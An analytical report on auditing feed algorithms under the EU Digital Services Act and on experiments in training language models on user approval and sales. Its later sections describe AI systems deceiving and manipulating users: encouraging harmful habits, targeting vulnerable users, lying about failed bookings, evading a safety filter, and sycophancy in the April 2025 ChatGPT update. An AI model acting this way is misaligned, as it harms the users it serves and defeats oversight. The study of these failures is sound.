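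Milli and colleagues also built a feed directly from participants' stated preferences. They scored roughly 20 tweets per participant, giving each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and used the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because readers saw fewer attacks on their own side, but they still saw about as many attacks on the other side. A platform that ranked posts this way might please its users but also give them an even more one-sided view of politics.

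This result depends partly on the small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement. Readers might welcome civil posts from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. In the same study, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side, so the drawback may be fairly easy to avoid. A harder problem is that platforms observe clicks constantly but rarely ask users what they want.

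### AI agents as test users

Recruiting people is expensive, and an auditor cannot change a participant's age to see how the feed responds. Comparing the feeds of a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old doesn't isolate the effect of age, because the two probably also behave differently. Researchers have therefore long used "sock puppets", fake accounts that follow a script, but simple scripts imitate people poorly.

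In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model. They ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting just after the American presidential election began. They assigned 80 accounts to each of 14 personas, invented people whose backgrounds and political views came from census and survey data.

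The experiment worked as follows:

1. The model, GPT-4o, received a description of the persona and chose which of X's suggested accounts to follow.
2. Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, split evenly between X's algorithmic "For You" feed and its chronological "Following" feed.
3. For every post, the model chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers recorded more than 200,000 views of posts.
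4. For each persona, 20 accounts kept the original profile. Three other groups of 20 each showed X a different location, age or gender, while the description given to GPT-4o stayed the same.

The researchers varied location through the IP address, age through the declared date of birth, and gender through the display name. They kept the model's instructions the same, so a consistent difference between the groups should come from how X responded to the profile.

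Software then classified the posts. "Polarising" posts set social groups against each other in moral terms. The table gives the percentage change in how common each type was when an account moved from the Following feed to the For You feed:

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change, all agents | Change, left-leaning agents | Change, right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
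| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Not statistically significant.

The 39.2% increase in toxic posts can sound more alarming than it is, because it is a rise from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Right-leaning posts became more common for agents of both political leanings, so X was not simply showing each side posts it agreed with. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so these figures measure the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of ranking alone.

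Changing the profile had little effect on average. Two of 18 estimates appeared significant, with an older age increasing toxic posts and a more urban location reducing polarising ones, but neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests. However, the effects varied between personas by more than chance would explain. At the 5% threshold, 26 of 252 persona-level estimates were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. The same change could increase a type of post for one persona and reduce it for another, so an audit that reports only averages could miss discrimination against a particular group.

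GPT-4o may not behave like the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues reply that their method needs only consistent behaviour that is realistic enough to trigger personalisation. This defends the profile comparisons well, because any constant bias in the model's behaviour cancels out, but it is less convincing for the figures for left-leaning and right-leaning users. If GPT-4o, playing a progressive, opened the replies to insulting posts more often than real progressives do, X might have sent those accounts more insults, and some of the 80.3% increase would be an artefact. The researchers also told the model to interact with at least one post in every five, which many real users would not do.

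The accounts were all new, and the election period was an unusual time to test a political feed. Agents also cannot replace the most valuable part of the Twitter audit, which was asking real users about the posts they saw. They can record what a feed shows, but GPT-4o's opinion of a post is poor evidence of whether a human reader would have wanted it. A sensible auditor would use agents to search for suspicious differences and then ask real users about the important ones.

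### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors and researchers access that these outsiders lacked. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Four articles are most relevant to feeds:

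- Article 34 requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, including harm to minors, elections and users' mental health. It must also do this before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
- Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks.
- Article 37 requires the platform to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year, give it all relevant data and publish its report.
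- Article 40 gives approved researchers a right to request data for studying these risks. Other researchers can use whatever is publicly accessible on the platform's interface.

Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, describes the system as self-assessment with outside checks, which depends on the platform's willingness to cooperate. Requiring the platform to write the initial assessment is reasonable because it knows its product best, but the platform also chooses who checks that assessment.

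Article 40 could let researchers improvise less than they did for the Twitter audit. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using Article 40 to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

### What the audits concluded about feeds

The large accounting firms EY, KPMG and Deloitte carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that most opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were positive, some with comments. Only X, audited by FTI Consulting, received negative opinions on those articles. The auditors were less lenient about other duties, and every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, according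 to Compact (2026).

The auditors said very little about whether recommender systems, the software that selects posts for a feed, were harming anyone. In its YouTube report, EY states that it gives no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn.

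The auditors checked what platforms disclosed about their feeds and which controls they offered. EY compared YouTube's documentation and code with its public explanation of how it recommends videos. EY also changed the user settings and concluded that they affected the recommendations, according to a passage quoted in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). KPMG could not get enough evidence that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the audit period. These checks are useful, but a platform could pass them all even if its feed kept teenagers up late at night.

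The first audits covered addictive design least where it caused the most concern. KPMG reached no conclusion on whether TikTok had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks, and EY reached none for Facebook and Instagram. Both firms cited the Commission's open investigations. X was also under investigation, but its auditor, FTI, still reported that the company had failed to assess properly how its recommender system affected systemic risks.

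Auditors were still leaving these gaps two years later. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that KPMG again declined to judge several of TikTok's duties, including its protection of minors. Deloitte excluded seven subjects from its audit of the shopping site Shein, among them how Shein explained its recommender systems and let users change them.

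### Objections to the standards

An auditor has to decide what counts as compliance before testing for it. Holznagel found that EY mostly copied the text of the law as its criteria for Facebook, and added "management's definition" where Facebook had supplied one. For instance, Facebook had defined "timely" in one article of the law as within 72 hours. Under its contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. An auditor that accepts a platform's definitions without question is checking the platform against a standard the platform wrote.

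Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep the user's choice of this feed, and Holznagel notes that EY did not mention this as a problem. EY had not worked out whether the law required the choice to last, so it had no standard for judging the setting.

Audit firms can also apply the same article differently. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that the value of recommender audits depends on which firm conducts them and how it defines the main terms. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' duties on influencer advertising and found that every platform passed, even though their auditors appeared to understand the duty differently.

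The auditors have a partial excuse, because nobody has settled how much compulsive use a platform may tolerate, and an accounting firm is not an obvious authority on that. The EU's detailed audit rules also require auditors to test algorithms only where they have "reasonable doubts". Holznagel replies that research, press reports and whistleblowers have supplied plenty of reasons for doubt, and that auditors may run tests without them. He is right about the large feeds. Even without a legal limit on compulsive use, an auditor could report how many minors use an app after midnight and whether the platform's safeguards change that number.

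### Objections about independence

The auditors say they avoid subjects under investigation because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. An industry group whose members include EY, KPMG and Deloitte recommended this approach. Albert suspects the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds no exception in Article 37 that would allow auditors to skip these subjects, and notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully. As at Wells Fargo, the audits left out the subject that mattered most. The auditors could instead have reported what they found and added that the Commission might know more.

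X's response to its critical auditor, FTI, is more worrying. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, partly because the Commission was still investigating, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO belonged to the industry group and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

Other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors from time to time so that auditors don't grow too close to their clients, so a change is not suspicious in itself. Auditors also sometimes give unfavourable reports on the platforms that pay them. In 2026 FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. It also found that AliExpress, which KPMG had audited in the first round, had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products worked well enough. But FTI's loss of X as a client may make other firms more reluctant to criticise the platforms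 they audit.

A rising pass rate is therefore hard to interpret. KPMG (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Positive opinions with comments made up the rest, so the figures appear to leave out duties on which auditors gave no opinion. If so, replacing a critical auditor with one that withholds judgement would improve the figures even if the platform changed nothing.

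### The Commission's case against TikTok

KPMG had declined to judge TikTok's design, but on 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act through infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission said TikTok had not properly assessed whether these features caused compulsive use and had not done enough to prevent it.

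According to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană*, TikTok's risk assessment had ignored how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. Both would be sensible counter-metrics for a product that competes for users' time. The European Commission also concluded that users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and that parents needed time and skill to set up the parental controls.

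The Commission had studied TikTok's internal data and documents, reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. Article 37 also gives auditors access to all relevant data, so the difference probably had more to do with willingness to reach a conclusion than with access. Unlike the auditors, the Commission does not depend on TikTok for future contracts.

Some of the public evidence is weaker than the announcement suggests. A Commission spokesperson said that TikTok was the most-used platform after midnight among 13-to-18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7% of those aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on it (TRT World, *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*). These figures show heavy use, but a popular app without autoplay might also have heavy users. A/B tests that switched off autoplay or infinite scrolling for some users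 would be much better evidence of the design's effects.

The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

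On 6 November 2026 the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's For You feed responds to a user's interest in sadness, isolation or body image with more and more similar videos (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Pressing "not interested" may not help, because the algorithm gives more weight to watch time than to users' wish to see less (Respekt, *TikTok vede uživatele do králičích nor smutku, říká Evropská komise*). The Commission wants TikTok to make changes such as giving more weight to explicit preferences and switching off watch time as a ranking criterion. TikTok said the claims contained fundamental inaccuracies and that it gives users direct control over what they see.

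The remedy resembles the stated-preference feed that Milli and colleagues simulated, which reduced sadness and anxiety. It should help people who want to escape a rabbit hole, but it may do little for a depressed teenager who says she wants more videos about loneliness, so TikTok would still need a limit that doesn't depend on what she asks for.

The wider case has moved slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
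| February 2024 | Commission opens its investigation |
| October 2025 | Preliminary finding on researchers' access to public data |
| December 2025 | TikTok makes binding commitments on advertising transparency, ending that part of the case |
| February 2026 | Preliminary finding on addictive design |
| July 2026 | Preliminary finding on the protection of minors |
| November 2026 | Preliminary finding on rabbit holes |

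The Commission had not fined TikTok when it announced the November finding, according to *TikTok, în vizorul Comisiei Europene pentru afectarea sănătății mintale a utilizatorilor*. TikTok can still inspect the file and reply in writing before any final decision. Investigators can take the time to be thorough, but a 13-year-old who joined TikTok when the case opened was nearly 16 when the finding was announced. The auditors' silence on the same questions matters because an annual audit could have raised them much earlier.

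### How far the Act reaches chatbots

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first time it had placed a chatbot in the Act's strictest category. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI's duties to assess and reduce risks, hire an auditor and share data with researchers apply from January 2027.

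The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. It is unsettled whether the duties cover conversations that involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and think the chat function is arguably one. The Commission says it will be able to investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

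A narrow reading would leave out much of the risk, since a chatbot can flatter or distress a user without looking anything up. Even under a broad reading, outside researchers would have less data than they have for public feeds, because conversations are private.

Other assistants that search the web could receive the same designation if they pass 45 million monthly EU users. A companion app that only chats with its user would probably fall outside the strictest rules whatever its size, because it doesn't search the web or spread users' posts to the public. Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms on the same day, do spread users' posts.

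## Experiments that train language models on approval and sales

Twitter's ranking software could only choose among posts people had already written, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training it on users' approval can change what it tells them. In two experiments from 2024 and 2025, researchers trained language models on approval or sales and then looked for harm. Both experiments relied mainly on simulated users, so the field data that companies published in 2026 is a useful comparison.

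### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, each with some probability. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples replies, scores them and adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out the usual objective, which is to raise the reward without moving too far from the starting model. In simplified form, training maximises:

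average reward − *β* × distance from the starting model

Suppose a gambler asks whether to keep buying lottery tickets. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the starting model gives honest advice 90% of the time and encouragement 10% of the time. The gambler gives a thumbs-up to 50% of honest replies and 70% of encouraging ones. With the standard measure of distance, fully maximising the objective multiplies the odds of encouragement by *e* to the power 0.2/*β*. Encouragement therefore rises from 10% of replies to 45% if *β* is 0.1, and to 86% if *β* is 0.05.

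The training reward includes the user's approval but not whether the advice helped. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give several reasons why approval and benefit can differ. People like replies that support their views, they often rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and they can't see everything a chatbot does. Training then favours replies that influence the rater, even if they serve the user badly, and this can happen without the model intending it.

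### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Another model wrote the openings of about 128,000 conversations in four settings:

| Setting | What the user brought | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A wish to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
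| Booking help | A request for a ticket or reservation, which the booking tool failed to make | Claim success, steer the user away from booking, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
| Advice on actions | Doubts about trying something risky | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A question that revealed the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

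Training went in rounds:

1. The current model answered simulated users. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the users, except in the advice setting, where the researchers found it unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
2. The simulated user rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and does not need paired replies to the same prompt.
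5. They repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction suggested taking medication from work and selling it to pay for tickets. The trained model called her plan "clever" and told her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. Problematic behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

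### Singling out 2% of users

At first, every simulated user could be won over by harmful replies. The researchers thought this unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people would appreciate an uncomfortable truth. They mixed "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, with others who did not. A short profile described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

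Being a small minority doesn't protect these users. The profile is part of the prompt, so training can push replies in different directions for different people. If another gambler prefers honesty by the same margin, encouragement falls from 10% of replies to 1.5% when *β* is 0.1. The formula doesn't depend on the share of vulnerable users, although in practice the model must encounter enough of them in training to learn the pattern.

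The model could also identify gameable users from clues that did not mention gullibility. In one follow-up, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

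Half the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so the results don't show that a model could find a 2% minority without an obvious clue. But a chatbot that remembers past conversations may well have such clues.

### Why standard tests missed it

The researchers ran the trained models through published tests of sycophancy and toxicity. One sycophancy test measures whether a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. Another measures whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution is more positive when the user claims to like the work. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

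These are average-case tests, and their prompts lack the clues that set off the harmful behaviour. If a model harms a vulnerable 2% of its users every time and never harms the others, a perfectly representative test will measure a harm rate of 2%. A test that includes none of the vulnerable users will measure 0%, however many prompts it contains. An auditor therefore has to sample deliberately for rare harm.

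The harmful behaviour often carried over from the training conversations to new situations. For example, a model trained to give risky advice also consistently lied about bookings. The tests did not cover the relevant behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have helped much either. The researchers gave a model trained with 10% gameable users a private scratchpad, where it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This could reassure a careless auditor. Such notes may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply, so they are also poor evidence that it intends to manipulate anyone.

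A second model could recognise blatant harm in conversations like those used in training, but it often missed subtler steering. This check is hard for outsiders to repeat because usually only the developer has access to those conversations.

### Which safeguards helped

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Harm fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. In therapy conversations, the examples improved the model's test scores without making it much safer, which is arguably worse than no effect.

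Filtering conversations before each update worked better. GPT-4o-mini read them and rejected those it considered harmful. The filter had four versions: a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and one that used rejected conversations as bad examples. Filters often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder to catch because a friendly remark about bad weather in New York looks like ordinary advice. The filter had access to the failed booking, and its instructions explicitly described hiding errors from the user as deception. Wells Fargo's bankers responded similarly to a quality check by moving money into unwanted accounts.

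In therapy talk, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but training on the borderline ones that got through still led the model to encourage harmful habits.

### How realistic the simulation was

Some of the settings made harm more likely. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took the risky action had a good experience, which could improve the ratings they gave later. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. The experiment is good evidence that it can emerge in small models.

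Their thumbs-up signal was also cleaner than a real one. A developer usually can't rank every conversation by satisfaction and pick the extremes, because few users leave ratings and some rate carelessly. Noisier ratings could slow the learning of harmful behaviour, or prevent it where vulnerable users are rare, but a popular chatbot also has far more conversations to learn from. The researchers also cite a study by Wen and others in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the raters about whether answers were correct.

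### Competing for customers, voters and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete with rivals for an audience's approval. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

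For each source, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the version most of them preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained it to predict their comments on both versions. The trained models then wrote from 1,024 new sources in each setting, and GPT-4o judged whether their writing was harmful.

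The results for text feedback, which won slightly more contests on average, were:

| Setting | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Harmful outputs before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% → 7.2%; populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
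| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% → 6.4%; populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% → 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% → 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% → 1.4% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll in a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

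### Problems with the sales experiment

Some of the best-known figures from El and Zou are misleading because they combine results from different training methods or models. El and Zou report in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure is from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure is from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, deceptive marketing rose by only 5.7%. The abstract's election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in harm.

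The 14.0% rise also amounts to only about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times, and in two runs it flagged the same share before and after training. This is very weak evidence that training made Llama a more deceptive seller. Qwen's social media result is much stronger, since disinformation nearly tripled and the three runs agreed closely.

The labels are also debatable. For "disinformation", GPT-4o checked for numbers that were not in the source, so it would flag a true statistic missing from the source and miss a false claim without numbers. The populism check was based on phrases such as "take back", which are common in ordinary campaign speeches. Human reviewers agreed with 18 of 20 judgements on misrepresentation, but 20 judgements are too few to show whether GPT-4o is accurate enough to measure harm that occurs in 1% or 2% of texts.

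The simulated customers had unusual biographies, and the paper's two samples describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When the researchers replaced the biographies with details such as age, education and income, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. But election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

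El and Zou also asked real people to choose between product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This supports the claim that a model can learn to sell from simulated customers' feedback, but it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading descriptions, or that real customers would have rewarded deception once the product arrived. The significance test treated all 925 choices as independent, although they covered only 49 pairs of descriptions, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

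### Larger models and real users in 2026

Three studies from 2026 support the general mechanism fairly well, although none repeats the 2% experiment with real users. The best-known case of approval training in a deployed product is an April 2025 update that led ChatGPT to flatter users.

Meta has published the most field data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 70-billion-parameter models to make AI characters more engaging on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from a model of annotators' preferences. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on a measure of how much active users engaged.

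The exception was version 12, which scored too high on its own reward. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on prompts from real users, but in only 43.7% on internal prompts. Among real users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. This is good evidence that a large model can exploit errors in its reward. But Meta was only checking whether the reward still predicted engagement, so the result doesn't show whether more engaged users were better off.

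Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, came closer to that question. They studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. In simulated conversations, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote four possible replies at each turn, and software chose the one that scored best on a given reward. Compared with choosing at random, the effects were:

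| Reward | Predicted share of users who return | Messages expressing distress | Words per user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User agrees with the chatbot | +1.5 points | −2.9 points | −2.4 |
| User writes longer messages | −1.1 points | +2.4 points | +3.2 |
| Mixture of 26 signals | +1.5 points | −0.1 points | −0.3 |

A manager who saw only the first two columns of results would consider the agreement reward a success, because it seems to bring users back and relieve their distress. But users also wrote less, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that they were disclosing less distress, not feeling better. The length reward had the opposite fault of drawing users into dwelling on their problems.

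The company then tested a model trained on the mixture for three weeks, with about 6,700 real users in each group. The share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, and users expressed more insight and positive feeling. This suggests that a broader reward can raise engagement without the obvious harms. But the company did not measure symptoms of depression in this test, and it did not try the agreement reward on real users because it considered that unsafe. The simulation may also be wrong about some behaviour, because real users agreed more with the new model, while simulated users agreed less with most of the trained models, though those models were trained from a different base model.

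The best recent evidence on targeting comes from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in their instructions instead of training them on sales. In one example, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When instructed to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher "considering how tight things are right now".

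To check for targeting, the researchers compared customers who said money was extremely tight with otherwise identical customers who said it was not an issue. Across nine open models, the sales goal increased how often the models used a customer's situation as leverage by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight. Disclosing distress had a similar effect of 6.7 points. But the models did not target every weakness, as they exploited customers who admitted knowing little slightly less than those who claimed knowledge.

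Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used distress or money trouble to do it. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, which promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what users believe. The GPT-6.1-sol result suggests that a capable model need not use that ability against customers, at least when the pressure comes from instructions. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the model would behave the same way if a company trained it on sales.

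## ChatGPT in April 2025: a model update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, largely because people in a trial had liked it. The new version praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the episode that week, briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and at more length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Employees' accounts came out in November in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former staff, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

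### What changed in training

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial on its own, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

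Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change shifts 20% of the weight to users' ratings, the honest reply still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change shifts another 20%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

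Neither of OpenAI's posts gives the weights assigned to the reward signals, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, writing that each change "may have played a part". It also defended the ratings, saying they are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

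### What each check could see

In the offline tests, the new model answered fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. The company's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk. The omission is hard to excuse because OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

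OpenAI's safety tests could stop a release. They mostly looked for ways a malicious user could do harm, but also covered questions about suicide and health. Excessive praise for a well-meaning user's business plan is a different problem. OpenAI also ran some tests for deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress over time.

Expert testers came closest to catching the sycophancy. They talk to each new model to judge whether it behaves as it should, a step staff call a "vibe check". OpenAI says that some of them found the model slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and some were more worried about tone and style. According to employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a channel to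 discuss the model's sycophancy. The two accounts could both be accurate if the complaint never reached the formal review.

The last step was an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new model. They preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it. Good ratings in the test showed that the training had worked as intended, but did not show whether the answers had improved. The return rate was a more independent measure, though flattery can raise it too.

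### The decision to release

The update had good results, but a few experts had a bad feeling about it. OpenAI decided to release it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

The decision was hard because experienced testers may dislike changes that ordinary users welcome, and a company that let every uneasy employee veto a release would rarely update anything. But the update was not urgent, so OpenAI could have spent another week reading conversations from the trial to find out whether the testers were right.

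Commercial pressure probably made waiting less attractive. Nick Turley, who oversaw the update and became head of ChatGPT that year, had started systematically measuring how often people used the product. By April 2025 the share who returned each day or week had become an important metric. According to the Times investigation, engineers made many candidate versions, selected a handful on intelligence and safety scores, and compared those on users' preferences and return visits. This doesn't establish that return visits were a reward signal in training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* goes further than this evidence when it summarises the investigation as showing that OpenAI optimised the chatbot specifically for interaction. Even without such a signal, though, a company that repeatedly picks the version people return to most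 will end up with a chatbot suited to bringing them back.

### Complaints and rollback

Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI responded to the complaints on the night of Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

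Public complaints worked quickly here because the flattery was crude enough for people to laugh at, but they were much less effective against a milder form. The restored version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to preserve improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

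OpenAI also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, block a launch even if the A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have blocked the April update. The company said it would also add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to "long-term user satisfaction". This should help with advice that users come to regret, but someone can enjoy flattery for months without regretting it. OpenAI also still makes all these decisions itself, since none of the new rules lets an outside auditor delay a release.

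### Mental health crises and the question of cause

In March 2025, Altman and other executives began receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. At the time, OpenAI searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

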